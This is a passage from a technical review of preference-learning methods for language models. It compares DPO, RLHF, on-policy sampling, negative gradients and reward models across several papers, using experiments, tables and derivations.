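The experiments fit this explanation better than theirs. On TL;DR with Pythia-2.8B, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 47.3% of the time, compared with 72.0% for RLHF and 73.0% for the reverse-KL method. Preference distillation, which minimizes the forward KL for each pair, with the reward model's prediction as the first argument, reached 73.8%. With Pythia-6.9B it scored 83.9%, against 84.0% for the reverse-KL method and 55.6% for DPO. Preference distillation therefore did about as well as the reverse-KL method at both sizes by learning from a reward model, even though it kept the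 forward direction.

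## The case for on-policy samples and negative gradients

Tajwar and colleagues tested on-policy sampling and negative gradients on problems ranging from a toy task to a 7-billion-parameter model. They found that both help when the reference policy rarely generates the best responses. They also classify DPO as mode-seeking, the opposite of what Ji and colleagues concluded.

### Sorting the methods

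The comparison first classifies methods by the two main ingredients, on-policy samples and negative gradients, and by whether they make several updates on the same fresh sample.

| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes |
| DPO, IPO | no | not applicable | yes |
| Pref-FT | no | not applicable | no |
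| Offline RWR, offline best-of-N | no | not applicable | no |
| Online RWR, online best-of-N | yes | yes | no |

REINFORCE is a simpler relative of PPO that uses each sample for one update and then discards it. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss instead of the logistic one. The other methods only train the model to imitate responses. Pref-FT fine-tunes on the preferred response from each pair and ignores the rejected one. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) fine-tunes on all responses, weighting each by the exponential of its reward. Best-of-N fine-tunes on the highest-scoring of N responses.

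PPO and DPO both have a negative gradient, so that can't explain why they differ, though it could explain why both do better than imitation. If this classification captures what matters, any advantage of PPO over DPO has to come from on-policy sampling, and the new samples are useful only because a reward model scores them.

### A toy problem with a known reward

The simplest experiments used a task in which the prompt is one token from a vocabulary of 100 and the response is a string of ten tokens. A response's reward is the average of its tokens' fixed rewards. The reference policy favors low-numbered tokens. One of the two reward functions peaks at token 70, which the reference policy seldom produces, and the other peaks at token 20, close to the tokens it already prefers. Tajwar and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on the true rewards, so errors in a reward model could not affect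 the results.

To test on-policy sampling, one experiment varied how many responses online best-of-N collected before sampling again from the current policy. Smaller, more frequent batches gave better results with both reward functions. Stale samples did much less harm when the reward peaked near the reference policy's most likely responses.

To test the negative gradient, they compared IPO with offline RWR and offline best-of-N on the same fixed data, and IPO produced better policies. They then added a term to best-of-N that lowers the probability of the responses that were not the best, which closed most of the gap to IPO. This is the paper's cleanest evidence for the negative gradient, because the two versions of best-of-N differ only in that term. The benefit was smaller when the reward peaked near the responses the reference policy favored. In that case, plain best-of-N beat IPO in an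 even simpler version of the experiment with one-token responses.

### Three tasks about length

The next experiments used language models and a reward that depends only on the length of the response. The models trained against a reward model fitted to preference pairs, as in RLHF, but Tajwar and colleagues could check the results against the true reward. They built three versions:

- In Min Length, shorter responses are better, so the ideal response is empty. The reference policy rarely writes anything close to that.
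- In Mode Length, the best responses are near 203 tokens, the average length in the dataset, and the reference policy already writes many of these.
- Skew Length also rewards short responses, but 95% of the responses in the preference data have been cut short. The dataset covers the good responses and looks little like the reference policy's own output.

In Min Length and Skew Length, PPO learned faster and reached shorter responses when it trained on fresher samples, and DPO beat Pref-FT and offline RWR. In Mode Length, neither on-policy samples nor negative gradients made much difference, and all the methods did about equally well.

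Reusing samples did little harm to PPO, which performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Best-of-N improved with a second update but got worse with many. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's safeguard against stale data, which removes a sample from the gradient once the policy has moved too far from the one that generated it.

They also combined on-policy samples with negative gradients. On-policy DPO samples several responses from the current policy, ranks them with the reward model, turns the ranking into preference pairs and applies the DPO loss. The table compares it with the alternatives. The first column gives the average reward on the toy problem with the distant peak, where the contrastive method was IPO. The other columns give the average response length in tokens, where lower is better.

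| Method | Toy problem, reward | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Online RWR | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On-policy DPO was best or tied for best in every setting. In Min Length, it converged in 0.4 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for offline DPO and 4.8 for PPO. In Skew Length, offline DPO stopped improving after about seven minutes, well short of the best solution.

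These numbers support the claim that a given loss works better with fresh samples, but they give much weaker support to the claim that fresh samples make PPO better than DPO. PPO beat the offline method only on the toy problem. In Min Length, offline DPO did far better than PPO, and in Skew Length, the reported spreads (14.0 for offline DPO and 11.1 for PPO) are too large to tell which did better.

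On the length tasks, offline and on-policy DPO also differ in their labels. Offline DPO learns from the original labels, while on-policy DPO learns from labels that a separate reward model assigns to new responses, so an improvement could come from the sampling or the labels. In the toy problem, the true reward labels both datasets, so the increase in reward from 0.82 to 0.92 came from fresh samples alone.

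### Preference data at full scale

On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of instructions with simulated human feedback, Tajwar and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B as the reference policy. They sampled two responses to each prompt from it and used a "gold" reward model, a stand-in for human judgement, to pick the preferred one. REINFORCE and online RWR both achieved higher gold reward when trained on fresher samples. DPO improved on the reference policy more than Pref-FT did.

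With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a larger dataset whose responses come from many models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, DPO again improved much more than Pref-FT. The paper reports no on-policy DPO run at this scale, so the method that did best on its small tasks was not tested on realistic data.

Comparing DPO with Pref-FT is a poor test of the negative gradient, though, because the two methods have different optima. At best, Pref-FT copies the distribution of preferred responses. In the example with four responses, suppose the reference policy writes both responses in each pair and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. The preferred responses are then A, B, C and D with probabilities of about 0.462, 0.302, 0.157 and 0.079, and a perfectly trained Pref-FT policy would match them. Its average reward would be 0.77, compared with 0.55 for the reference policy and 1.21 for the target, so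 Pref-FT would get only a third of the way to the target even with unlimited data and training. (The paper does not include this calculation or the others below that use the example.) RWR is a fairer baseline because it has the same target as DPO, given enough data from the reference policy.

### Why the paper calls DPO mode-seeking

Tajwar and colleagues try to explain the effects of both on-policy samples and negative gradients by arguing that each makes training mode-seeking. Some parts of their argument are much better supported than others.

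Lemma 6.1 covers on-policy methods. For PPO and REINFORCE with a KL penalty, it is the familiar identity: maximizing the RLHF objective minimizes the reverse KL to the target policy. The lemma makes the same claim for online versions of imitation methods, but the proof simply assigns them the RLHF objective. For RWR this is wrong. When the samples come from the current policy, RWR's average update is

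$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning step with $e^{r/\beta}$ as the reward and no penalty for leaving the reference policy. With enough training, the policy would produce only the highest-reward responses instead of settling at the target $\pi^*$. The method concentrates probability because it maximizes reward, not because it minimizes the reverse KL to $\pi^*$.

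Lemma 6.3 covers offline imitation and is sound. Fine-tuning on responses sampled from the reference policy, each weighted by $F(x,y)$, minimizes the forward KL to a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}F$. With $F = e^{r/\beta}$, as in RWR, that distribution is the target policy.

DPO falls under Lemma 6.2, which is about the effect of adding a negative gradient to imitation. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. After one small step with learning rate $\eta$, a negative gradient of strength $c_2$ has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities by an extra

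$$\eta\,c_2\big(\|g_l\|^2 - g_l\cdot g_w\big)$$

By the lemma, for any preferred response, some rejected response makes this quantity positive or zero. This holds because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the gradients of possible rejected responses can't all line up closely with $g_w$. Also by the lemma, if $g_l\cdot g_w$ is negative or zero, the preferred response itself becomes more likely than it would through imitation alone.

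This guarantee is weak because it means only that a suitable rejected response exists, not that the dataset contains it. If the four responses have independent logits and training starts from the reference policy, $g_l\cdot g_w$ is −0.265 for a pair in which C beat A and +0.285 for one in which C beat D. Pushing A down therefore helps C, but pushing D down hinders it. To extend the result from one step to many, the proof also uses the same gradients for the runs with and without the negative term, although the two policies will by then differ.

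The larger problem is that the lemma compares only one good response with one bad one, whereas mode-seeking concerns how a policy divides its probability among good responses. The paper connects the two with a verbal argument that the probability taken from rejected responses goes mainly to the responses already most likely under the policy. Tajwar and colleagues accept that DPO does not minimize the reverse KL.

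A negative gradient doesn't determine whether a method follows the forward or reverse KL. Generalized DPO has a negative gradient, yet with many samples it follows the forward KL. The two papers disagree about DPO partly because Ji and colleagues judge it by which divergence the loss approximates, while Tajwar and colleagues judge it by how quickly training moves probability.

### Speed when the policy can reach the target

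Ji and colleagues' argument for the reverse KL depends on the policy being unable to represent the target. Tajwar and colleagues' argument relies instead on early stopping, so how the policy changes during training matters as well as where it would converge. In their summary of the paper, they say that the reverse KL can quickly move probability to a subset of the responses the target favors.

Their analysis gives every response its own adjustable logit. If $p_i$ is the current probability of response $i$ and $q_i$ its target, Lemma 6.4 gives the change in $\log p_i$ after one step, up to a constant that is the same for every response:

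$$\text{forward KL: } \eta\,(q_i - p_i) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL: } \eta\,p_i\Big(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\Big)$$

The forward step depends only on how far each response is from its target. The reverse step also scales with how likely the response already is, because a policy trained on its own samples gets little training signal about responses it rarely generates.

Theorem 6.5 uses these formulas to compare how the two divergences treat a pair of responses. In its most intuitive case, two good responses have the same target probability and both are well below it, but one is currently more likely than the other. The forward KL narrows the gap between them, while the reverse KL can widen it. Suppose a policy gives two good responses probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 and a bad one 0.75, and the targets are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. With a learning rate of 1, the forward step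 narrows the difference in log-probability between the good responses by 0.15, and the reverse step widens it by about the same amount. The reverse step is mode-seeking in the proper sense, even though the policy could match the target exactly.

The theorem also covers the case where two responses have the same target probability and the policy gives both a much higher one. In this case, the reverse KL reduces the probability of the more likely response, relative to the other, more sharply than the forward KL does.

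In the remaining case, which is the most relevant to speed, two responses are equally likely now but one has a higher target probability. According to the theorem, the reverse KL separates them faster. The proof shows that this requires the current probability to be greater than a value between the two targets, a condition the theorem includes only under "appropriate positive constants". If both responses have a probability of 0.05 and their targets are 0.30 and 0.15, the forward KL step separates their log-probabilities by 0.15 and the reverse KL step by only 0.035. The result is therefore reversed for good responses that the reference policy rarely writes. On-policy sampling and negative gradients helped most for those responses in the experiments.

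No pair in the four-response example meets the theorem's conditions, because the two responses in each pair differ in both current and target probability. The update formulas still apply. As in the earlier comparison, the reverse KL raises B, which is already common, more than the forward KL does, and raises C and D more slowly. At the same small learning rate, the forward step increases the average reward about 6% faster. If both steps are rescaled to the same length, the reverse step increases it about 3% faster. Neither difference would explain a large gap between trained models.

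The theorem therefore gives good support to the idea that the reverse KL favors what is already likely, but little support to the idea that it finds rare good responses sooner. It also compares exact gradients of the two divergences, and DPO follows neither in practice. Tajwar and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that fits their experiments better. As the policy changes, it starts to produce responses missing from the original dataset, and the reward model can score them. A loss with a negative gradient then gets a stronger signal from whatever samples are available. Tajwar and colleagues leave the effect of the reward model's quality to future work.

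### Negative gradients when a program checks the answer

Much of the later research on negative gradients comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. This method needs no learned reward model, and the KL penalty is often tiny or absent, so there may be no target policy of the kind discussed above. A common algorithm is GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

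*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests the two halves of this training separately, updating one version of the policy only on its correct answers and the other only on its wrong ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of math problems. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, and pass@256 is the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts.

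| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

A policy that only ever learned what not to write did almost as well as PPO on a single attempt at MATH, and it kept the base model's ability to find a solution in many attempts. Training only on correct answers raised pass@1 but lost much of that variety. (AIME 2025 has just 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points of pass@256.)

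Zhu and colleagues start their explanation with a single token. When the token appears in a wrong answer, the update lowers its logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model shifts towards the alternatives it already found most likely. These updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. Training on a correct answer raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others, including those of tokens that would also have led to a correct answer.

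This result supports the claim by Tajwar and colleagues that negative gradients help, but contradicts their explanation. They describe the negative gradient as mode-seeking, but in this experiment it preserved variety, while imitating correct answers reduced variety. One limitation is that Zhu and colleagues trained only two models, both from the Qwen family, and they recommend their method for models that already have strong prior knowledge. Penalizing mistakes can only help if the model's next-best guesses are good.

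Other groups see the same loss of variety. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, learned faster than GRPO at first. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, then fell sharply, and GRPO overtook it. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that operate websites, with entropy falling from 0.057 to 0.010 under RAFT++ and settling near 0.025 under GRPO. The paper attributes RAFT++'s lower entropy to the lack of a push against below-average attempts, but notes that no controlled experiment isolated this from the other differences between the two losses.

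Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tried to measure how much fresh samples contribute. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting task, using the same prompts and the same answer checker for each method. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the base model had written in advance gave 66.9% accuracy on test problems, no better than the base model's 67.3%. GRPO reached 77.8%. When the fine-tuned model wrote new answers over three rounds, accuracy rose to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap. The rest of the gap could come from learning from failures, from GRPO's 300 rounds of new samples or from its different training settings. The 3.2-point gain from resampling is uncertain, since evaluating the same model on another machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

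Negative gradients can also penalize correct steps in wrong answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) measured how a single GRPO update on a math problem changes the likelihood of the correct answers. That likelihood rose least on problems where some of the wrong answers were partly right, because the update penalized their correct steps along with their errors. The paper recommends penalizing selected tokens instead of whole responses.

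Researchers also disagree about how to handle problems on which every sampled answer is wrong. These problems provide no training signal in GRPO because every answer's reward equals the group's average. *Know What You Know* (2026) adds a fixed penalty for every answer in such a group. Yet Chaudhry notes that *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* attributes GRPO's main advantage to leaving these problems out.

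Zhu and colleagues found large differences between training on correct answers alone and training on wrong answers alone, although the two should be equivalent on average. For any problem, the probabilities of a correct answer and a wrong one add up to 1, so raising the first and lowering the second are the same objective with the same exact gradient. The differences must therefore come from estimating the gradient with only eight answers per problem and from the details of the updates.

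*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which Tajwar also co-wrote, uses this kind of equivalence. Its objective is the log probability of a correct answer, and the exact gradient is an average over correct answers alone. The practical version also lowers the probability of wrong answers, by subtracting an average over all the samples. That average is zero in expectation, so subtracting it makes the gradient less noisy while leaving the objective almost unchanged. The objective changes slightly because the method skips problems where none of the sampled answers is correct. The paper reports better results than GRPO on every model and task tested. This fits a conjecture in the 2024 paper that the negative gradient works by reducing noise in the learning signal.

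The equivalence requires fresh samples from the current policy, which DPO doesn't draw. If the reference policy generated the preference pairs, the raising and lowering halves of DPO's first update are equal on average, and dropping the negative half would only halve the step. After that update, the policy differs from the one that generated the data, and the two halves are no longer equal on average. The negative gradient then changes where offline training ends up. Without it, a policy trained on the pairs in the four-response example would stop at Pref-FT's average reward of 0.77 instead of reaching the target's 1.21.

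## The case for a separate reward model

RLHF's reward model learns from the same preference pairs as DPO, so it is unclear where any advantage over DPO could come from. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) frames this puzzle using the data-processing inequality, the information-theory result that processing data can't add information about its source. Fitting a reward model can lose some of the information the pairs contain about preferences, and sampling from the policy can't restore it, so on this view RLHF should at best match DPO.

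A third explanation for why online RLHF often does better than offline DPO is that a reward model learns more from the preference pairs than a policy does. This would be true regardless of the KL direction used in training or the source of the responses.

### When the two routes are equivalent

Suppose a reward model can express exactly the rewards that DPO's policies express implicitly. Both methods then minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so the best reward model, $\hat r$, is the DPO policy's implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Putting it into the formula for the target policy gives

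$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp(\hat r/\beta) = \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \pi_{\text{DPO}}$$

Perfect reinforcement learning on that reward therefore returns the DPO policy. Swamy and colleagues prove this assuming the model can represent the best DPO policy. The result doesn't depend on how many pairs there are or how well they cover the possible responses, so with poor data both methods make the same mistakes.

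In the proof, both methods start with a forward KL from the annotators' choices to the model's predicted choices. This KL compares the probabilities of two outcomes for each pair, so it differs from the fit direction that Ji and colleagues discuss, which compares distributions over responses.

### Testing the equivalence

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two routes also match in practice, using Pythia models and the TL;DR summarization task. They trained the online policies with DPO's loss instead of PPO so that both routes used the same optimizer. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, was trained on the same preference pairs, and had one extra linear layer. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring summaries formed a new preference pair.

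Online training beat offline training under the same settings and number of gradient steps, with GPT-4o as the judge and three training seeds. Tuning had raised the offline baseline's scores well above those in earlier work, so the baseline wasn't weak. Online training also improved a policy that had already finished DPO, and it did so more than a second pass over the original pairs did. Both sides used the same loss, so the direction of the KL is unlikely to explain this gap.

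Two further experiments tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made the optimization easier. Online training also improved the DPO policy when the fine-tuned model had written all the responses in the training pairs, which is evidence that the advantage of reward models isn't limited to varied data.

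The models did differ in how well they judged responses. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, a policy trained to judge by its own log-probabilities without a reference policy, and a DPO policy judging by its implicit reward. The reward model was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by the policy without a reference and then the DPO policy. They ranked in the same order at choosing the best of many new summaries. However, better classification doesn't guarantee better writing. In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that models trained offline were better at classifying responses but worse at writing them than models trained online.

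### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward model does better because judging a response is often simpler than writing a good one. They illustrate this with a maze, where a reward model only has to learn that paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others. A few examples can show this. A policy, however, has to learn which way to turn at every point.

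RLHF first fits a reward model to the preferences. If neural networks tend to learn simple functions when simple functions fit the data, the reward model will be simple. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches the whole set of policies, including many whose implicit rewards are complicated, and needs more data to choose among them.

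This is compatible with the equivalence result because it concerns which functions training finds, not which functions the models can represent. It also explains how RLHF could do better without new information, because a preference for simple rewards is an assumption that, if correct, reduces the data needed. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF would match DPO restricted to these policies, provided the policy can represent the optimum for the learned reward. Nobody knows how to impose that restriction on DPO directly.

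The evidence that judging summaries is simple comes from varying the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries nearly as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This shows that judging summaries doesn't need a large model, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to write. The hypothesis is favored largely because it wasn't refuted while the alternatives failed their tests, and Swamy and colleagues say that those tests can't conclusively rule out the other factors.

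### When one of the models is not good enough

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the reward model and the policy can both represent their targets. A reward class is misspecified when it doesn't contain the true reward, and a policy class is misspecified when it doesn't contain the target policy. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, there are four cases.

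| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the target** | Both methods reach the target | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy class is misspecified** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

The four-response example shows how each method can outperform the other. Suppose again that the policy can only be the reference policy or the narrow one that almost never produces A. RLHF with the correct reward chooses the narrow policy, which has an objective value of 0.593, against 0.550 for the reference policy. DPO with unlimited pairs from the reference policy chooses the reference policy, which has an average loss of 0.693, against 1.000 for the narrow policy. The narrow policy has the higher loss because its implicit reward implies that annotators will almost always prefer B to A. They prefer A in 27% of those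 comparisons, and the DPO loss penalizes such confident errors heavily.

Now suppose the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model can only distinguish A from the other three responses. The best such model scores B, C and D about 1.31 higher than A. RLHF then produces B too often and C and D too rarely, and its objective under the true reward is 0.780. DPO reaches the maximum of 0.870 because it has no separate reward model to limit it.

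A separate reward model is a disadvantage when it is weaker than the policy. Shi and colleagues point out that OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. But a small reward model isn't necessarily misspecified, as the summarization results show.

RLHF's advantage when the policy class is misspecified doesn't clearly favor the reward-model explanation over the KL-direction one. Shi and colleagues score every policy by the RLHF objective under the true reward, so the best policy is the one with the lowest reverse KL to the target. RLHF optimizes that score directly once it has the right reward. A misspecified policy class is also where Ji and colleagues expect the KL direction to matter.

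Shi and colleagues also study online DPO, which trains on new pairs as the policy changes. With suitably chosen pairs, its updates approximate those of RLHF as long as the implicit rewards are close to the true ones, but it can't always match RLHF when only the policy class is misspecified. When the policy and reward classes are both misspecified but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. This doesn't solve the puzzle of the shared labels, because Shi and colleagues label the new pairs with the annotators' true preferences, which gives online DPO human information that the other two methods lack.

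### Fewer samples when the reward is simple

Another result from Shi and colleagues holds even when neither class is misspecified. They construct a task in which each response has $d$ features but only $k$ affect the reward. With $n$ preference pairs, DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a reward model restricted to $k$ features can reduce its error to about $k\log d/n$. With 1,000 features, five of which matter, the second error is about 29 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO doesn't get this advantage because a reward that depends on few features doesn't necessarily correspond to a similarly simple policy.

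This result makes the argument about simple rewards precise, but only for one constructed task and a reward model restricted to a few features. A more practical method, which penalizes the size of the weights instead of limiting their number, has a weaker guarantee of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. In the same example, this beats DPO's bound only up to about 29,000 pairs. Developers don't usually build either constraint into a reward model, so the result carries over to language models only if ordinary training already favors simple rewards, as Swamy and colleagues suppose.

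### Passing the reward model's knowledge to DPO

If the reward model is what matters, an offline method should benefit from one too. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, using dialogue prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. A large "gold" reward model supplied the preference labels and evaluated the results. The learned reward model and the policies all started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model.

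Their offline method, DP3O, trains a reward model on the pairs and then adds its predictions to DPO's labels. If $q$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled choice, and $p$ is the probability from the policy's implicit reward, the loss for one pair is

$$-\big[\alpha + (1-\alpha)q\big]\log p - (1-\alpha)(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. Smaller values make the policy learn how confident the reward model is, so a slight preference counts less than a clear one. The method needs no new responses, and it keeps DPO's forward KL for each pair.

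Zhang and colleagues compared it with iterative DPO, in which the policy generates eight responses to each prompt, a reward model selects the best and worst, and DPO trains the policy on that pair. They ran three rounds, each using a third of the prompts. The table shows results for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, averaging each method's win rates against the fine-tuned model and against the dataset's preferred responses.

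| Method | Source of the preference labels | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | original labels | 63.3 |
| Iterative DPO | policy's implicit reward | 66.8 |
| DP3O (offline) | original labels and reward model's probabilities | 68.0 |
| Iterative DPO | reward model's choices | 72.7 |
| Iterative DP3O | reward model's probabilities | 74.3 |

DP3O closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Against the dataset's preferred responses, DP3O won 53.2% of comparisons and iterative DPO won 61.1%, so the abstract's description of their performance as comparable is generous. But DP3O trained faster, taking 1.55 hours compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO.

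The reward model and the new responses both seem to help. Adding the reward model without new responses raised the average win rate by 4.7 points, adding new responses without a separate reward model raised it by 3.5, and adding both raised it by 9.4. The comparison isn't a perfect factorial experiment, because DP3O uses probabilities where iterative DPO uses only the reward model's choices, but these results make it hard to attribute the whole gap to either one.

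The learned reward model also matched the gold model's preference probabilities more closely than DPO's implicit reward did, and it was better at finding the best and worst of up to 16 responses. Some of this advantage may come from the training settings. Zhang and colleagues say they used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, but their appendix lists a learning rate ten times the policy's and a batch size twice the policy's for the reward model.

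Another experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, did use the same learning rate for both kinds of model. They replaced the training labels with coin flips and trained each for three epochs. DPO's implicit reward memorized the random labels almost perfectly, while the reward model barely fitted them at all. They attribute this to the output layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the reward model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters and produces one number per response, while the policy's has about 103 million and contributes a term for every token. The result fits the idea that a reward model learns simpler functions, and suggests that the two kinds of model may be less interchangeable than the equivalence theorem assumes. However, the test shows only what each model fits easily in three epochs, not everything it could represent.

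### A reward model needs responses to score

Supporters of the sampling explanation can reply that a reward model's labels are useful only on responses that some policy has generated. Experiments by Swamy and colleagues give this reply some support. When the fine-tuned model had generated all the responses in the original pairs, training on new responses from the same model, labelled by the reward model, did about as well as offline DPO. Results improved when the new responses came from the DPO policy, which was better than the fine-tuned model.

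Swamy and colleagues argue that sampling isn't strictly necessary, because in theory one could calculate the best policy directly from the reward model. That is easy with four possible responses, but with a language model it would mean working out the value of every partial response, so in practice training has to sample. The data-processing inequality limits how much information the pairs contain, but not how much computation is needed to use that information. The experiment with extra prompts tested whether more samples help, but not whether it helps to take them from an updated policy.

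How well sampling works also depends on the quality of the reward model. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a portion of the human labels. They then used this "weak teacher" to label pairs for training a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, both offline and online. They also trained the larger model online with a dedicated reward model. The table shows how often another reward model scored the trained model's responses above those of the fine-tuned model.

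| Training | Helpful and Harmless (%) | TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, dedicated reward model | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Online DPO, weak teacher | 55.1 | 46.2 |
| Offline DPO, weak teacher | 61.3 | 56.6 |

Both weak-teacher runs gave more weight to pairs on which the teacher was confident. With the weak teacher, online training did worse than offline training on both datasets, and on TL;DR it left the model worse than before training. In the paper's main results, what appears to be the same offline setup scores higher, at 73.3% and 62.7%, which would widen the gap between offline and online training.

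Afzali and colleagues blame distribution shift, arguing that the teacher was trained on a fixed set of responses and couldn't reliably score the different ones the policy generated during training. But the dedicated model was also trained in advance, and it is about the same size. Its training data probably suited the task better. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having a separate reward model, because the weak teacher is one too, trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

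A different experiment in the same paper compares reward models with DPO policies as judges. Averaged over two small models and three datasets, the reward models agreed with human labels 64.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the DPO models. The method may be unfair to DPO, though, because according to the paper's description, the DPO models chose the response with the higher raw likelihood, which tends to favor short responses, rather than the one with the higher log-ratio to the reference policy.

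Zhang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they corrupted the preference labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, with an average win rate of 54.4% against 49.1%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, below offline DPO's 37.6%, because it kept training on the choices of a reward model that had learned very little. DP3O, which used a reward model's probabilities but no new responses, reached 39.9%.

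## Does the forward-KL theorem describe DPO as it is run?

The theorem that connects DPO to the forward KL covers a generalized loss with infinitely many responses per prompt, whereas ordinary DPO uses two. Ji and colleagues say that DPO follows the forward KL "in its general form", but summaries of the result tend to omit this qualification. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, for example, presents the result as applying to the ordinary DPO loss.

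Besides the number of responses, ordinary DPO differs from the theorem's setting in its labels, and the claims about modes assume different coefficients from DPO's. (None of the papers contains the four-response calculations below, or the derivative that comes first.)

### Where the negative gradient goes

Differentiating the $K$-sample loss gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sum_i p_f(i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}_{\text{push-down}} - \underbrace{\sum_i p_r(i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}_{\text{push-up}}\Big]$$

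During training, the first term lowers the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its share under the policy, and the second raises it in proportion to its share under the reward. When there are two responses and a human chooses between them, the terms combine into the usual DPO gradient.

Now let $\beta_\pi$ be 1 and let $K$ grow. As in the EXO proof, the push-down term then becomes an average over the current policy's responses. What it averages is the score, the gradient of a response's log-probability, and that average is always zero:

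$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In their proof, Ji and colleagues replace a sum of probability ratios with its limit, $K$. The term disappears because $K$ is constant and so has zero gradient.

With $\beta_\pi = 1$, the negative gradient averages to exactly zero in the limit where the forward-KL result holds, leaving only the push-up term, which is offline reward-weighted regression. Tajwar and colleagues found that contrastive losses such as DPO and IPO usually beat reward-weighted regression on the same fixed data. That would be odd if DPO with two responses were already close to the limit.

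### A blend in place of the policy

With DPO's coefficients, $\beta_r = 1$ and $\beta_\pi = \beta$, the theorem concerns the blend $\tilde\pi_\theta \propto \pi_\theta^{\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta}$, not the trained policy itself. When $\beta$ is small, the blend is mostly the reference policy. As the number of responses goes to infinity, the push-down term approaches the average of the policy's score under the blend. This average is generally not zero once training has moved the policy, so some negative gradient remains.

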